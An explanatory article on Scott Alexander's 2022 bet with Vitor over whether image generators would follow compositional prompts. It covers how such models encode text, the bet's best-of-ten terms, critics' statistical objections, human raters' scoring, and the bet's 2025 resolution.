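# Public wagers and forecasts on whether image generators understand compositional prompts

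## What image generators could not do in 2022, and who expected what

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. OpenAI introduced one of the best known, DALL-E 2, in April 2022. Users soon noticed that it produced highly skilled images but mishandled a certain kind of prompt, and they disagreed in public about how long that weakness would last. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that image models would correctly depict a set of such prompts by 2025. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued with Alexander over what such an improvement would prove, and forecasting sites asked their members related questions.

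Scott Alexander's September 2022 Astral Codex Ten post, *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, gives a simple example of DALL-E 2 failing to follow a compositional prompt. Alexander asked for a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid to the right and a green table under everything. The results included most of the requested elements, such as spheres, cubes, red and yellow, and the sphere was on the cube more often than chance would predict, but the overall arrangement did not match the prompt. An earlier request for a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth, had produced images ranging from a library with a stained-glass window to a half-human, half-raven creature.

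Image generators in 2022 lacked a grasp of compositionality, the property by which the meaning of a phrase depends on its parts and how they are combined. "The horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" use the same words but call for different pictures. Attribute binding is the narrower skill of attaching each property to the right object. When OpenAI presented the first DALL-E, it illustrated this skill with "a hedgehog wearing a red hat, yellow gloves, blue shirt, and green pants", which requires matching four colours to four garments. A spatial relation is the stated position of one object relative to another, as in "a red cube on top of a blue cube". Counting is usually discussed alongside these skills. When Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022), in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, asked for "a pear cut into seven pieces arranged in a ring", one picture in ten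 showed seven pieces, and those could hardly have come from a single pear.

Marcus and colleagues also recorded what DALL-E 2 did reliably. When a caption named two or three objects, nearly every picture contained all of them. Properties named in the caption generally appeared too, though not always on the right object.

### How a generator read its prompt

DALL-E 2 and its Google rival, Imagen, both generated images by diffusion. In training, a network is given pictures with random noise added and learns to remove the noise. It can then start from pure noise and produce a new picture step by step. To let the prompt guide those steps, a text encoder turns the words into numbers, called an embedding. If the embedding loses a distinction in the prompt, it is hard to recover in the later stages.

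DALL-E 2 took its encoder from CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model with one half for captions and another for images. CLIP learns from captioned pictures collected from the internet, roughly 650 million of them in DALL-E 2's case according to *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history. Training rewards it for giving each picture an embedding close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. The route from prompt to picture, as Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, describe it, then has four steps:

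1. CLIP converts the prompt into a text embedding.
2. A second network, the prior, works from the prompt and that embedding to an image embedding, meaning the numbers CLIP might have assigned to a fitting picture. It makes two attempts and keeps the one closer to the text embedding.
3. A diffusion model, the decoder, paints a small picture of 64 by 64 pixels from the image embedding.
4. Two further diffusion models enlarge the picture to 256 and then 1,024 pixels a side, without consulting the prompt.

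If y is the prompt, x the picture and z the picture's CLIP embedding, the system models the probability of a picture given a prompt as P(x | y) = P(x | z, y) · P(z | y). The prior supplies P(z | y) and the decoder supplies P(x | z, y), so the picture depends heavily on what z contains.

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, explained why CLIP might capture little about arrangement. CLIP is trained, in effect, on retrieval, which means finding the picture that belongs to a caption. A few thousand photographs will seldom include two with the same objects in opposite roles, so a model that detects "horse", "grass" and "eating" will usually find the right one whatever the order of the words. To check this, they shuffled the words in the captions of two standard retrieval datasets and retested several models, most of which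 lost only a little accuracy. They then built a test in which word order mattered, giving each model a picture and two captions that differed only in which object had which role or property. Guessing would score 50%. CLIP scored 62% on properties, 56% on spatial relations and 61% on verbs.

When the researchers added captions with scrambled word order to the training batches as wrong answers, performance on order and composition improved markedly, which supports their diagnosis. Not every model that links pictures to text had this weakness, since BLIP scored 88% on properties. Word order also had some influence on the images, though not reliably in the way that grammar requires. *Playing with DALL·E 2* reports that moving the word "surrealistic" around a prompt, without changing the prompt's meaning, produced quite different puppies.

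Ramesh and colleagues at OpenAI had already reported that DALL-E 2 did worse on the red and blue cubes than GLIDE, an OpenAI generator with no intermediate CLIP embedding. They suggested the cause was that CLIP's embedding does not explicitly bind attributes to objects. In one check, they passed a picture through CLIP and used the decoder to reconstruct it. The reconstruction swapped the colours of two objects. They had also kept a separate channel that carried the text directly to the decoder, hoping it would help with binding, but it helped little.

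Imagen, introduced in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022), encoded its prompts with T5-XXL, a language model with 4.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) that had been trained on text alone. The researchers froze T5-XXL and passed its output, a sequence of embeddings, to the diffusion model, which could use the whole sequence while generating the image. Averaging the sequence into a single vector gave clearly worse results.

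Saharia's team at Google compared versions of Imagen that used two different text encoders, T5-XXL and CLIP. The two scored about the same on automatic measures for ordinary photo captions. On DrawBench, the team's own set of 200 harder prompts, human raters preferred the T5-XXL version in all 11 categories, which included colours, counts and positions. The raters' preference does not prove that the pictures were correct, and the developers ran the test themselves. Still, the result is consistent with a guess by Yuksekgonul and colleagues that the language model accounted for Imagen's better compositional results. *oboro* (2025) notes that later generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 paired CLIP with T5. Saharia's team also found that enlarging the text encoder improved the pictures much more than enlarging the part of the model that generates the image.

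### Three expectations

Google published the Imagen paper in May 2022 but did not release the model publicly. So Alexander had mainly seen DALL-E 2's failures when he wrote in his post on stained glass that "a slightly better language model would solve most of them". He expected the problems to go away "with a few months of future research", and said some larger model might already have solved them.

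Vitor objected in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. He thought the failures showed that such systems had no internal model of the world, and he considered this the central problem. He believed language models had the same defect and did well only when a request left room for interpretation, as with poetry. "Truly solving this issue seems AI-complete to me," he wrote, meaning as hard as building a general intelligence. Alexander replied that most of the supposedly AI-complete flaws of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had disappeared in newer versions, and that "you really do just need scale". He offered to bet $100 on the raven prompt alone. Vitor wondered whether that test captured his main objection, and asked for several prompts that combined concepts in different ways. They agreed on five prompts, three of which had to succeed for Alexander to win.

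Vitor and Alexander were forecasting slightly different things. Vitor's claim was about *truly* solving the problem, and a model could draw three scenes out of five without doing that. Alexander had conflated improving a model's handling of prompts with making the model bigger. Imagen's results favoured better prompt handling, but they came from changing the kind of encoder as well as its size.

Marcus had broader doubts. In their DALL-E 2 report, he and his co-authors singled out compositionality, "in the Fregean sense of meaning derived from parts", as particularly problematic. (The German logician Gottlob Frege is usually credited with the principle.) Marcus had long argued that pattern-learning networks need to be supplemented with symbol manipulation, meaning explicit operations on structured propositions that a system can store, retrieve and compare.

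The argument is older than image generators. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn observed that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Thoughts built from parts that can swap places would explain this. They argued that the neural networks of the day could learn either sentence without the other, so nothing in their design guaranteed that a network able to represent one could represent both. One of Marcus's favourite cases, in which a generator draws the astronaut on the horse when the prompt puts the horse on the astronaut, seems to show the same problem in images.

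### Does scale fix the phenomenon or the examples?

Alexander defended his side of the wager in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. He described a cycle in which a new system appears, Marcus shows that it fails at something trivial and concludes that the task needs real intelligence, and a year or two later a bigger system does the task. As evidence, he tested the newest version of GPT-3 on prompts that Marcus had published as failures of GPT-2 and the original GPT-3. It got five to seven of the nine GPT-2 prompts right, depending on how strictly he graded, and he gave it four and a half out of six on the GPT-3 prompts. He also tried a similar example for each prompt, in case OpenAI had fixed the published ones by hand, and found no sign that it had. Based on this pattern, he expected that within "a year or two" a DALL-E 3, much bigger but otherwise hardly different, would solve DALL-E 2's problems.

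In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus acknowledged that newer models no longer failed on particular examples, but argued that they still made the same kinds of errors in physical, social and practical reasoning. He wrote that they had more data about how people string words together but still lacked "cognitive models of the world". Because the companies kept their training data secret, outsiders could not rule out that it included the published examples. He offered a bet of his own that, given free access to GPT-4, he and his collaborator Ernest Davis would find plenty of new failures within a day.

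Davis also objected that Alexander had retested only the prompts the older model got wrong, so he could not have noticed any that only the newer one got wrong. This matters a good deal when a model's answers vary from run to run. If a model has an even chance of answering each question correctly, re-asking the questions it got wrong will appear to fix about half of its mistakes. When Davis went through the full set of questions from an earlier article, he found a much smaller gain, and the newer model got some questions wrong that the older one had got right.

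Alexander turned down the GPT-4 bet because he expected to lose it. His second reply, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) carried on 11 June, distinguished the narrow claim that the next update would fix particular small problems with DALL-E from a broader one. He doubted that Marcus wanted to dispute the narrow claim. The wager with Vitor tested something close to it, so even a clear win for Alexander would not refute most of Marcus's position.

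The wide claim was that world-modelling might be a deep form of pattern-matching that appears once a network is large enough. Alexander pointed out that GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 and reasoned better, and he saw no reason to assume the trend would stop short of human level. He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%, and asked whether the child had a world model. He called himself "close to 50-50" on the wide claim. He closed with five probabilities on Astral Codex Ten, including 66% that the first widely recognised general AI would both descend from deep learning and lack deliberately added symbolic machinery of the kind Marcus advocated, and 40% that it would need no further paradigm shift.

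In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus accepted those two as bets. He put the chance that a shift was needed at 90%, against the 60% that Alexander's figure implied, and the chance that symbol manipulation would be part of it at 80%, against 34%. The 34% slightly overstates what Alexander had conceded, because it includes the 10% he gave to a general AI that did not descend from deep learning. That leaves 24% for a descendant with symbolic parts. Asked what would change his mind, Marcus named a GPT-10 that was merely a bigger GPT-3 and could follow whole novels and films, answer subtle questions about the characters and tell viewers when to laugh.

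### Bets, markets and polled forecasts

A bet reveals less about the bettors' beliefs than a probability forecast does. Someone who stakes an amount *a* to win an amount *b* comes out ahead on average if the probability of winning exceeds *a*/(*a* + *b*). With $100 on each side, the threshold is 50%, so the wager implies that Alexander thought success more likely than not and Vitor thought the reverse. Either of them could have been 55% or 99% confident. But a bet does require both sides to agree in advance on a test, a date and someone to judge disputes.

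In a prediction market, many people trade shares in the answer to a question. A share might pay 1 if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no. At a price of 0.70, a trader who believes the chance is 80% expects to gain 0.10 on each share, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Observers read the price as the crowd's estimate of the probability. Manifold uses play money, which makes it easy to open a question on nearly anything but weakens the penalty for careless trades. When there is little trading, the price can also be far from what most informed people think.

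On Metaculus, each forecaster enters a probability and can revise it as news arrives. The site combines these forecasts and records everyone's accuracy. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

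Markets and polls, like bets, need a resolution, which is a ruling on how the question came out under criteria written beforehand. One resolved question is little evidence of a forecaster's skill, since sensible 70% forecasts miss three times in ten. Alexander's five probabilities are in a form that can be scored, but two run until 2030, and the other three can't be resolved until most people agree that general AI has arrived.

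## The terms of the 2022 wager and how hard they were to meet

Alexander first offered a bet on the raven picture alone, giving image models until the end of 2024. Vitor asked for several prompts instead, and his example on Astral Codex Ten was two interacting objects with two relevant properties each. Alexander then wrote the five prompts and proposed the remaining terms.

On 1 June 2025, the two bettors would give the prompts to the best image model available, as chosen by Alexander. The model would generate ten images for each prompt, the same number DALL-E 2 produced. A prompt passed if at least one of its images showed the scene "correct in every particular", and Alexander needed three passes to win. The loser would pay $100, and Alexander would announce the result on his blog. If the two disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would judge, with someone called Cassander as backup.

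Companies often kept their best models private in 2022, so Alexander added a clause letting either man use a model himself or persuade someone with access to run the prompts. Failing that, they would look at what he called "the rigged public demos", and neither would pay unless they agreed that one man was obviously right.

Accounts of the stake differ. Surge AI, a data-labelling company that assessed Alexander's first claim of victory, wrote that he stood to win $3,000 but gave no source. In the original comments, Alexander named $100 in both his first offer and the final terms. He repeated that figure in 2025, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, when he asked Vitor to pay.

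In 2022 Gwern argued that garbled lettering in pictures was a problem specific to DALL-E 2, and that the way OpenAI had built the system on CLIP seemed to have made its compositionality worse. This was closer to Alexander's position than to Vitor's, since it implied that a differently built model could do better.

### What the prompts tested

| Style | Scene | What the model had to get right |
|---|---|---|
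| Stained glass | A woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder, and a key in its mouth | Two linked positions: the raven on the woman, the key in the raven's mouth |
| Oil painting | A man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat | The hat on the cat, and the direction of the man's gaze |
| Digital art | A child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert | The bell on a particular part of the llama |
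| 3D render | An astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick | The lipstick on the fox, and the fox in the astronaut's grip |
| Pixel art | A farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball | The colour of the ball, in an unlikely setting |

The prompts were harder than they look because most of the scenes contain something that pictures usually show differently. People wear top hats and lipstick more often than animals do, and basketballs are usually orange. A reader on Astral Codex Ten compared the red basketball to a wineglass filled to the brim or a clock showing 6:37, where a model may draw the ordinary version of the object instead of the one requested. According to Alexander, the models of 2022 tended to combine the pieces in whatever way seemed most plausible, and a model that did this would keep putting the lipstick on the astronaut.

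The farmer prompt required the least compositionality. Its main words suggest much the same scene in any order, so a model could draw it correctly without using the grammar, as long as it could make a basketball red. The raven prompt was much harder, because the raven had to be in the right place and have the key in its mouth.

No prompt tested counting, since each named object appeared once. None specified left or right, asked for something to be absent, or matched Vitor's own example of two objects with two properties each. Passing three of the five would therefore leave much of compositionality untested.

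The wording was also ambiguous. In the original thread on Astral Codex Ten, a reader pointed out that the man could be the one in the top hat and the astronaut the one in lipstick, and asked whether a picture would count if it followed the grammar but not the obvious meaning. Alexander's terms had no rule for this. It mattered most for the hat, because if either wearer was acceptable, the prompt would no longer test attribute binding. Surge AI later found that its own raters disagreed over the cat prompt because of this ambiguity.

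Alexander changed the prompts once after the bet began, replacing the humans with robots because Google's Imagen would not draw people. In his September 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten, he described this as a demand that was not in the original bet, but in his 2025 account he says that he and Vitor agreed to it. The change did not affect the hat, bell, key or lipstick, but it complicated the last prompt, which now required a figure recognisable as both a robot and a farmer.

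### What ten tries were worth

The best-of-ten rule made the bet much easier to win than "three out of five" suggests. Let p be the probability that a single image is right in every particular. The probability that all ten images fail is (1 − p)^10, so a prompt passes with probability

q = 1 − (1 − p)^10.

There are ten ways to choose which three of the five prompts pass and five ways to choose which four do. The probability of winning is therefore

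P(win) = 10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵.

A model that gets one image in ten right would fail all ten attempts at a prompt 35% of the time and pass the prompt the other 65%. Across five prompts, it would have a 34% chance of passing exactly three, a 31% chance of passing exactly four, and a 12% chance of passing all five, for a 77% chance of passing at least three.

| Chance that one image is right (p) | Chance that a prompt passes (q) | Chance of winning with ten images per prompt | Chance of winning with one image per prompt |
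|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | 6% |

To have an even chance of winning, a model would need to be right half the time with one image per prompt, but only about 6.7% of the time with ten. A model that got nine images in ten wrong would probably have won Alexander the bet, though it would be of little use to an illustrator unwilling to sort through them.

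These figures assume that every image is an independent attempt, which is doubtful. A model that gets a prompt wrong may make the same mistake each time. In the extreme case, where all ten images succeed or fail together, ten tries are no better than one, and the 77% falls to 0.9%. Real models lie somewhere in between. Alexander reported that PARTI, another Google model, passed two prompts and then got a third right in its eleventh image, so at least some of the variation between images was luck.

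The calculation also assumes that all five prompts are equally hard, but models managed the cat in its hat years before the raven with its key. A model that gets three prompts right one time in six and can never draw the other two still has an average success rate of 10%. But it must pass all three feasible prompts to win, so its chance of winning drops from 77% to 59%.

Small differences in the judge's strictness could matter as much as differences between models. If a lenient judge accepts 10% of a model's images and a strict one accepts 5%, the chance of winning is 77% with the lenient judge and 32% with the strict one. The terms did not define how red a basketball had to be, or what counted as holding a fox. Surge AI also described the requirement differently over time, as an "accurate" image in its first article and later as "perfectly correct".

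Requiring every detail to be right partly offset the generous number of tries. If a model guesses at five details of a scene and gets each right half the time, only one image in 32 has all five right, and the chance of winning the bet is about 13%. With four such details it is 45%. If only one detail is in doubt, a prompt passes 99.9% of the time, and guessing is almost sure to win the bet. This is a problem for the wager because Marcus, Davis and Aaronson had already found that DALL-E 2 usually included the objects a caption named, which left fewer details to guesswork. The odd pairings in the prompts gave some protection, because a model that always produces the usual pairing, such as a hat on the man, does worse than one that guesses.

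### Marcus's objections and the replies

Marcus attacked the design in September 2022, after Alexander announced that Imagen had met the terms. In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, Marcus (2022) compared the episode to Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic in 1904 but was responding to its trainer's tension. He argued that one cannot tell from a correct answer how it was produced.

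He thought the ten tries biased the wager from the start, and the calculation above largely supports him. He also objected to drawing conclusions from five items without any statistics, and did not consider three passes out of five "much evidence of anything at all". He noted that a fair coin lands heads five times in a row once in 32 attempts on average, so a short run of successes can easily be luck.

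The coin comparison is imperfect because a coin has a known 50% chance, while nobody knows how often a model without compositionality would draw a llama with a bell on its tail. It is more useful to compare two possible success rates. Under the earlier assumptions, a model that is right 10% of the time is about 17 times as likely to win as one that is right 2% of the time, so a win is decent evidence that a model's success rate is no longer near zero. But a model that is right 20% of the time is almost as likely to win as one that is right 90% of the time, so the bet cannot distinguish a mediocre model from an excellent one.

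Marcus also complained that Alexander had tried several models and celebrated the best result. Statisticians usually demand stronger evidence when someone runs several tests. One common method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Marcus counted five models, as listed in Alexander's post, but the post gave results for only four because Alexander had forgotten to test Midjourney. If each of four models had a 32% chance of meeting the terms, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed was 79%. However, Alexander had published the other scores, so readers could allow for this. The terms also let him choose the model and did not require him to do so before seeing its pictures.

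Alexander's terms called for a test on one day in 2025, but he treated the bet as winnable at any time before then. Each new model tested would have given him another chance to win by luck.

Marcus also objected to a homemade test because neural networks can succeed on cases close to their training examples and fail on ones further away. He cited Minerva, a Google model that could multiply two-digit numbers but failed on four-digit ones it had not seen. He added that Alexander had not used Winoground, a much larger published test of compositionality, and had used only prompts that DALL-E 2 failed, the same flaw Davis had found in Alexander's comparison of language models.

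Alexander conceded part of this in a reply that Marcus added to his article, saying Marcus had made some useful common-sense points about how sure anyone should be after five examples. But he had written in his original post that he was not claiming Imagen had fully mastered compositionality, only that it had improved enough to win and to provide "some evidence" that scaling and normal progress were enough for such gains. He stood by that phrase. The pass-rule calculation reasonably supports his claim of improvement, but it doesn't show whether scale was the cause, since five prompts can't distinguish the effect of a bigger model from that of a better text encoder.

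Alexander was firmer about Google, which Marcus had accused of granting exclusive access to a friendly journalist. He said he had begged for someone to run his prompts, and that an employee had asked permission and then run them exactly as requested. Marcus had repeatedly asked Google for access and got no reply. Even if the arrangement was innocent, it meant that outside critics could not repeat the test.

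A commenter who identified himself as Vitor also answered Marcus. He agreed that the bet was too generous to Alexander because it counted only the best sample, and said he had realised this shortly after making it but would not try to pull out. He had never expected the bet to settle a scientific question, but still thought it worthwhile because it made his intuitions falsifiable and made it harder for either side to change the criteria later. This is a sensible defence of a $100 bet between two people, but it does not refute Marcus's statistical criticisms.

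### Other wagers and offers

Alexander's bet with Vitor appears to be the only well-documented 2022 wager on whether image generators would learn to follow compositional prompts. Surge AI tried to start another after concluding that the original bet should stay open. The company predicted that future models would soon get all five prompts right, offered to "up the ante", and asked whether Marcus wanted to take the other side.

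Marcus explained three years later, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, that he had stayed out of the 2022 bet because he considered it "a stupid bet". He argued that developers could produce extra training examples for any known problem without finding a general solution. The bet he himself offered Alexander in 2022 was about GPT-4's reasoning in text. That year he also offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that artificial general intelligence would not arrive by 2029. Colleagues raised the sum to $500,000, but Musk did not accept.

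The GPT-4 offer was as favourable to Marcus as the image bet was to Alexander. Alexander needed three good pictures, one for each of three prompts, among the fifty that a model would draw, while Marcus needed to find "lots of examples" of failure among as many questions as he and Davis could ask in a day. A model that answered 95% of their questions correctly would still fail five in every hundred, but an image model with the same success rate would easily win Alexander's bet for him. A fairer contest would have measured the success rate on a large set of prompts that neither side had published beforehand, though this would have required a lot of work for a $100 bet.

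In November 2022 the blog Nintil sought bets of the form "By 2026, AI won't be able to do X". Nintil had asked DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney for a table with a monitor in the centre, a green speaker to the right, a laptop to the left and an espresso machine beyond the laptop, and none produced the requested scene. Nintil expected larger models with the same architecture to keep struggling with such arrangements, and thought that reliable composition would require training images with more complex scenes. But it predicted that well-ordered text in images would be solved by 2026, since Imagen could already produce it some of the time.

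People could also forecast how models would do on Alexander's five prompts without finding an opponent. In December 2022 Metaculus opened a question, *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality*, with Edwin Chen of Surge AI as judge instead of Gwern.

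## How human judges scored the wager from 2022 to 2025

Alexander scored the first round himself. In June 2022 DALL-E 2 failed all five prompts. He hesitated only over the farmer, whom DALL-E 2 had put in front of the cathedral instead of inside it, and wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he would have allowed the picture if he were being kind. Rejecting it was a fair reading of "correct in every particular", but he read the phrase more generously when he judged Imagen.

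By September 2022 Alexander had pictures from three more models. He gave Imagen three passes, PARTI two and Stable Diffusion none. Imagen's passes were for the cat, the llama and the basketball, and the basketball pass was the weakest. The figure with the ball was a robot in a little hat, which Alexander took as "sort of an attempt at a robot farmer". He argued that Imagen would have drawn a farmer as well as it drew the robot if the prompt had asked only for a farmer. That may be true, but the third pass then depends on a guess about a picture Imagen never produced. Without that guess, Imagen had two passes.

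Some readers thought that using robots had made the other prompts easier. They reasoned that people wear top hats more often than robots do, so replacing the man in the factory with a robot removed the most likely wearer of the hat. One reader tested this by giving DALL-E the robot version of the prompt, and all eight pictures it produced still put the hat on the robot instead of the cat.

### Surge AI's first evaluation

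Other readers thought Imagen should not have been given its three passes. In response, Edwin Chen of Surge AI had the company's raters judge the images in four separate exercises.

In one exercise, which Surge AI presented as a bit of fun, raters who had not seen the prompts guessed them from the pictures. One rater described the llama's bell as being around its neck, and another said it was hanging from its snout. None of the raters recognised the key in the raven picture, and they took it for a cane, an umbrella or a donut. For the picture of the cat in a top hat, they described a stage or a countertop, and nobody mentioned a factory.

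In the main exercise, ten raters saw each picture with its prompt and judged whether the two matched. Nine accepted the best cat picture, and seven accepted each of two others. Five accepted the best llama picture. The remaining prompts clearly failed. No rater saw lipstick on a fox or thought any of the robots looked like a farmer, and most of the basketballs looked more orange than red. Surge concluded that only the cat prompt clearly met the terms, for a score of one out of five.

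Two details of the set-up may have counted against Imagen. Surge's article gives the farmer prompt in its original wording, without a robot, so the raters may have been comparing a picture of a robot with a request for a farmer. They also seem to have judged only the pictures on Alexander's blog. He wrote in *Open Thread 242* that Google had sent him ten pictures per prompt, that he had published four, and that the other six did not change much. Surge acknowledged that Alexander might have sharper versions in which the lipstick was visible, but he had also failed the fox prompt, so sharper pictures of the lipstick could hardly have saved his claim.

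Surge had some raters draw their own robot farmers in a cathedral to show what a correct picture might look like. It also asked 20 raters to compare Imagen's pictures with a new set from DALL-E on a five-point scale, without telling them which model had made each one. The raters preferred Imagen on the raven, the llama and, narrowly, the cat, and DALL-E on the fox and the farmer. Alexander's scores, three for Imagen and zero for DALL-E, had implied a much wider gap.

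The comparison used different criteria from the bet, though. Raters gave credit for style and partial success, which the bet's best-of-ten rule does not. DALL-E could therefore win the farmer prompt with convincing pixel art and some plants in the background, even though several of its robots were outdoors. Individual raters also differed in their written comments. One of the 20 thought Imagen had drawn a robot inside a cathedral holding a red basketball, while the ten accuracy raters had rejected the whole set.

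Alexander accepted Surge's verdict, although the terms did not require him to, since the agreed judge was Gwern. In a notice preserved on *Edwin Chen*, an archive page on Chen's appearances in the blog, Alexander told readers that most people thought one or two of the prompts had succeeded "rather than the 3 I claimed". He retracted his claim, added it to his public list of mistakes, apologised to "Vitor and others", and said he would return to the matter in or before 2025.

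### The bell on the llama's tail

The phrase "correct in every particular" left much to the judge's discretion, as the llama prompt shows. It asked for a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail. Imagen's closest picture had a round object near the animal's hindquarters. Alexander counted this as a bell on a tail, and five of Surge's ten raters agreed. The other raters' objections were that the object was a globe, that the robot might be holding it, and that the rider looked more like a teenager than a child. In another picture, raters accepted that there was a bell but said it was on the llama's rump.

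A rule that requires every detail to be right can split a panel evenly even when most of its members would accept any single detail, so these judges could have disagreed without any of them being careless. To pass the picture, a judge has to decide that the object is a bell, that it is attached to the llama, that it is on the tail, and that the rider is a child. If 84% of raters would accept each detail, independently of the others, only half would accept the whole picture, since 0.84⁴ is about 0.50.

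The llama's five votes out of ten are also a rough measurement, and another ten raters could easily have passed it. If exactly half of all possible raters would accept the picture, a panel of ten has a 38% chance of a majority in favour, the same chance of a majority against, and otherwise ties.

That would have brought Imagen to two passes, one short of the three it needed. The 2022 claim depended on the farmer, on which the raters were unanimous. Even if Alexander was right to excuse the missing farmer because of the robots, the cathedral and the colour of the ball still counted against the picture.

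Later accounts of the llama were more definite than the vote. Chen wrote in 2024 that none of the llamas had a bell on its tail, but he didn't mention that his raters had split evenly on one. Alexander conceded in 2025 that the object was "more of a globe".

### January 2024: DALL-E 3 and Midjourney

Surge's second evaluation, reported in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (Chen, 2024), was more systematic. Chen collected ten pictures per prompt from DALL-E 3 and ten from Midjourney, 100 in all, and had five raters assess their accuracy. He had to reach a verdict because forecasting questions about the bet's outcome in 2023 depended on it.

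Midjourney failed on all 50 pictures. It often merged the astronaut and the fox into a single creature, and one farmer picture had a basketball in place of the sun. DALL-E 3 got the cat right in nine pictures out of ten and the farmer in two. It got none of the other three prompts right, so it scored two out of five. The bell was never near the llama's tail, and the key was never on the raven.

Eleven of DALL-E 3's 50 pictures were correct, or 22%. That rate would almost certainly have won the bet if the successes had been spread evenly over the prompts, but nine were for the cat prompt and two for the farmer prompt. The best-of-ten rule counted each of these prompts as a pass, although the results suggest that DALL-E 3 could draw the cat dependably and the farmer only occasionally. The raters were not especially harsh about the farmers, and Chen wrote that even the balls they accepted as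 red "could have been more obviously red".

Alexander needed a third pass to win, and two of the astronaut pictures came close. In one, the fox wore lipstick but seemed to float beside the astronaut. In the other, the astronaut was holding the fox, but whatever was at its mouth was not clearly lipstick. Chen expected an argument about these, so he asked people who write detailed image descriptions for Surge to describe both pictures without seeing the prompt.

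Chen printed two descriptions of each picture. Both people who described the first said the fox was floating, and one mentioned red lipstick. Both who described the second said the astronaut was holding the fox, but one saw a cherry coming out of its mouth and the other a tongue. Each picture therefore got only one of the two relations right. Chen chose which descriptions to print, calling them typical, so they serve more as examples than as a count of what viewers saw. But they support his ruling, and Alexander later gave much the same account, saying that the fox had lipstick in one picture but the astronaut "wasn't exactly holding it".

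Alexander accepted this result too, telling his readers that Chen had tested the new models and found that they did not quite pass. A majority of prediction market users had expected a pass, and some were much less gracious than Alexander.

### Late 2024: Imagen 3 without a judge

The next claims came from enthusiasts. A member of a Discord group told Alexander that a Google model had passed in September 2024, but he had not published the pictures and could not remember all the details. In December 2024 a contributor to the forum LessWrong posted results from Imagen 3, Google's newer model, and scored it four out of five. Only the raven prompt failed, because of several compositional mistakes.

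He used the four pictures that Imagen 3 produced at a time instead of the ten the terms allowed, which made the test harder to pass. A content filter also blocked some of the cat and farmer pictures. He was happy with all the remaining cat and farmer pictures and with three of the four llama pictures. By his scoring, the model succeeded on these prompts most of the time, whereas DALL-E 3 had succeeded on two of ten farmer pictures and none of the llama pictures.

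Alexander gave Imagen 3's December pictures three out of five. He accepted the cat, the farmer and the llama, whose bell was finally on its tail, but said the fox still had no lipstick. He also failed the raven picture, saying it wasn't stained glass. Alexander stood to gain from a high score, yet he was the stricter of the two and more careful about declaring victory than he had been in 2022.

Either score would have been enough to win, but Chen did not answer when Alexander tried to reach him. The LessWrong contributor considered Chen a very strict grader and wondered whether he would find the basketball red enough. Alexander decided to let the bet run to its deadline, so Imagen 3 never received an official ruling.

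### June 2025: GPT-4o and the red ball

On 1 June 2025, the date set in the bet's terms, a reader generated the five pictures with the image tool in OpenAI's GPT-4o. Alexander scored them five out of five and said each was the model's first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had "clearly won the bet". Alexander announced the result in a post on 8 July, with the judge's backing, which he had not had in 2022.

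His post gives the tool's release date as May 2025, which is wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) is dated 25 March. The software developer Simon Willison confirmed the release that day, writing in a blog post of the same title (Willison, 2025) that the feature was live for paying ChatGPT customers. He also recalled that OpenAI had first announced GPT-4o in May 2024, which may explain the error.

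The correction means the bet was less close than it seemed. The winning tool had been available for almost ten weeks by the deadline, and by Alexander's own scoring Imagen 3 had met the standard about six months early. That is still late in a three-year bet, and much later than he had expected in 2022. One reader, who thought the first success came on the last day after every earlier attempt had failed, argued that neither man should change his mind much.

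Gwern's only reservation was about the basketball. He said he was willing to call it red "because of the overall yellow tint", and mentioned colour constancy, the tendency of human vision to correct for the colour of the light, so that a white page still looks white under a yellow lamp. A red ball in yellowish light will have pixels closer to orange, but a viewer who corrects for the light will still see red. Several readers thought it was plainly an ordinary orange ball, and that an artist who had understood the request would have made it unmistakably red.

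Readers had other complaints. One noticed that the dark lines in the stained-glass picture, which represent the metal strips between the panes, often stopped without joining up, as real strips would have to. Another thought the factory looked more like an old boiler room. Even if a stricter judge rejected both the farmer and the stained glass, the cat, the llama and the fox would still give Alexander the three passes he needed. He would fall short only if the judge also rejected the factory, and even then the terms allowed nine more attempts at each prompt.

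Success on the first attempt is also much better evidence than one success in ten attempts. A model with an even chance of getting each picture right would get all five right on the first try only once in 32 times, while a model that is right nine times in ten would do so 59% of the time. This assumes that nobody made earlier attempts and discarded them, and the only evidence for that is the word of Alexander and the reader who helped him. Alexander concluded that the judges had been right to dismiss earlier models, which were "getting some of them right by coincidence".

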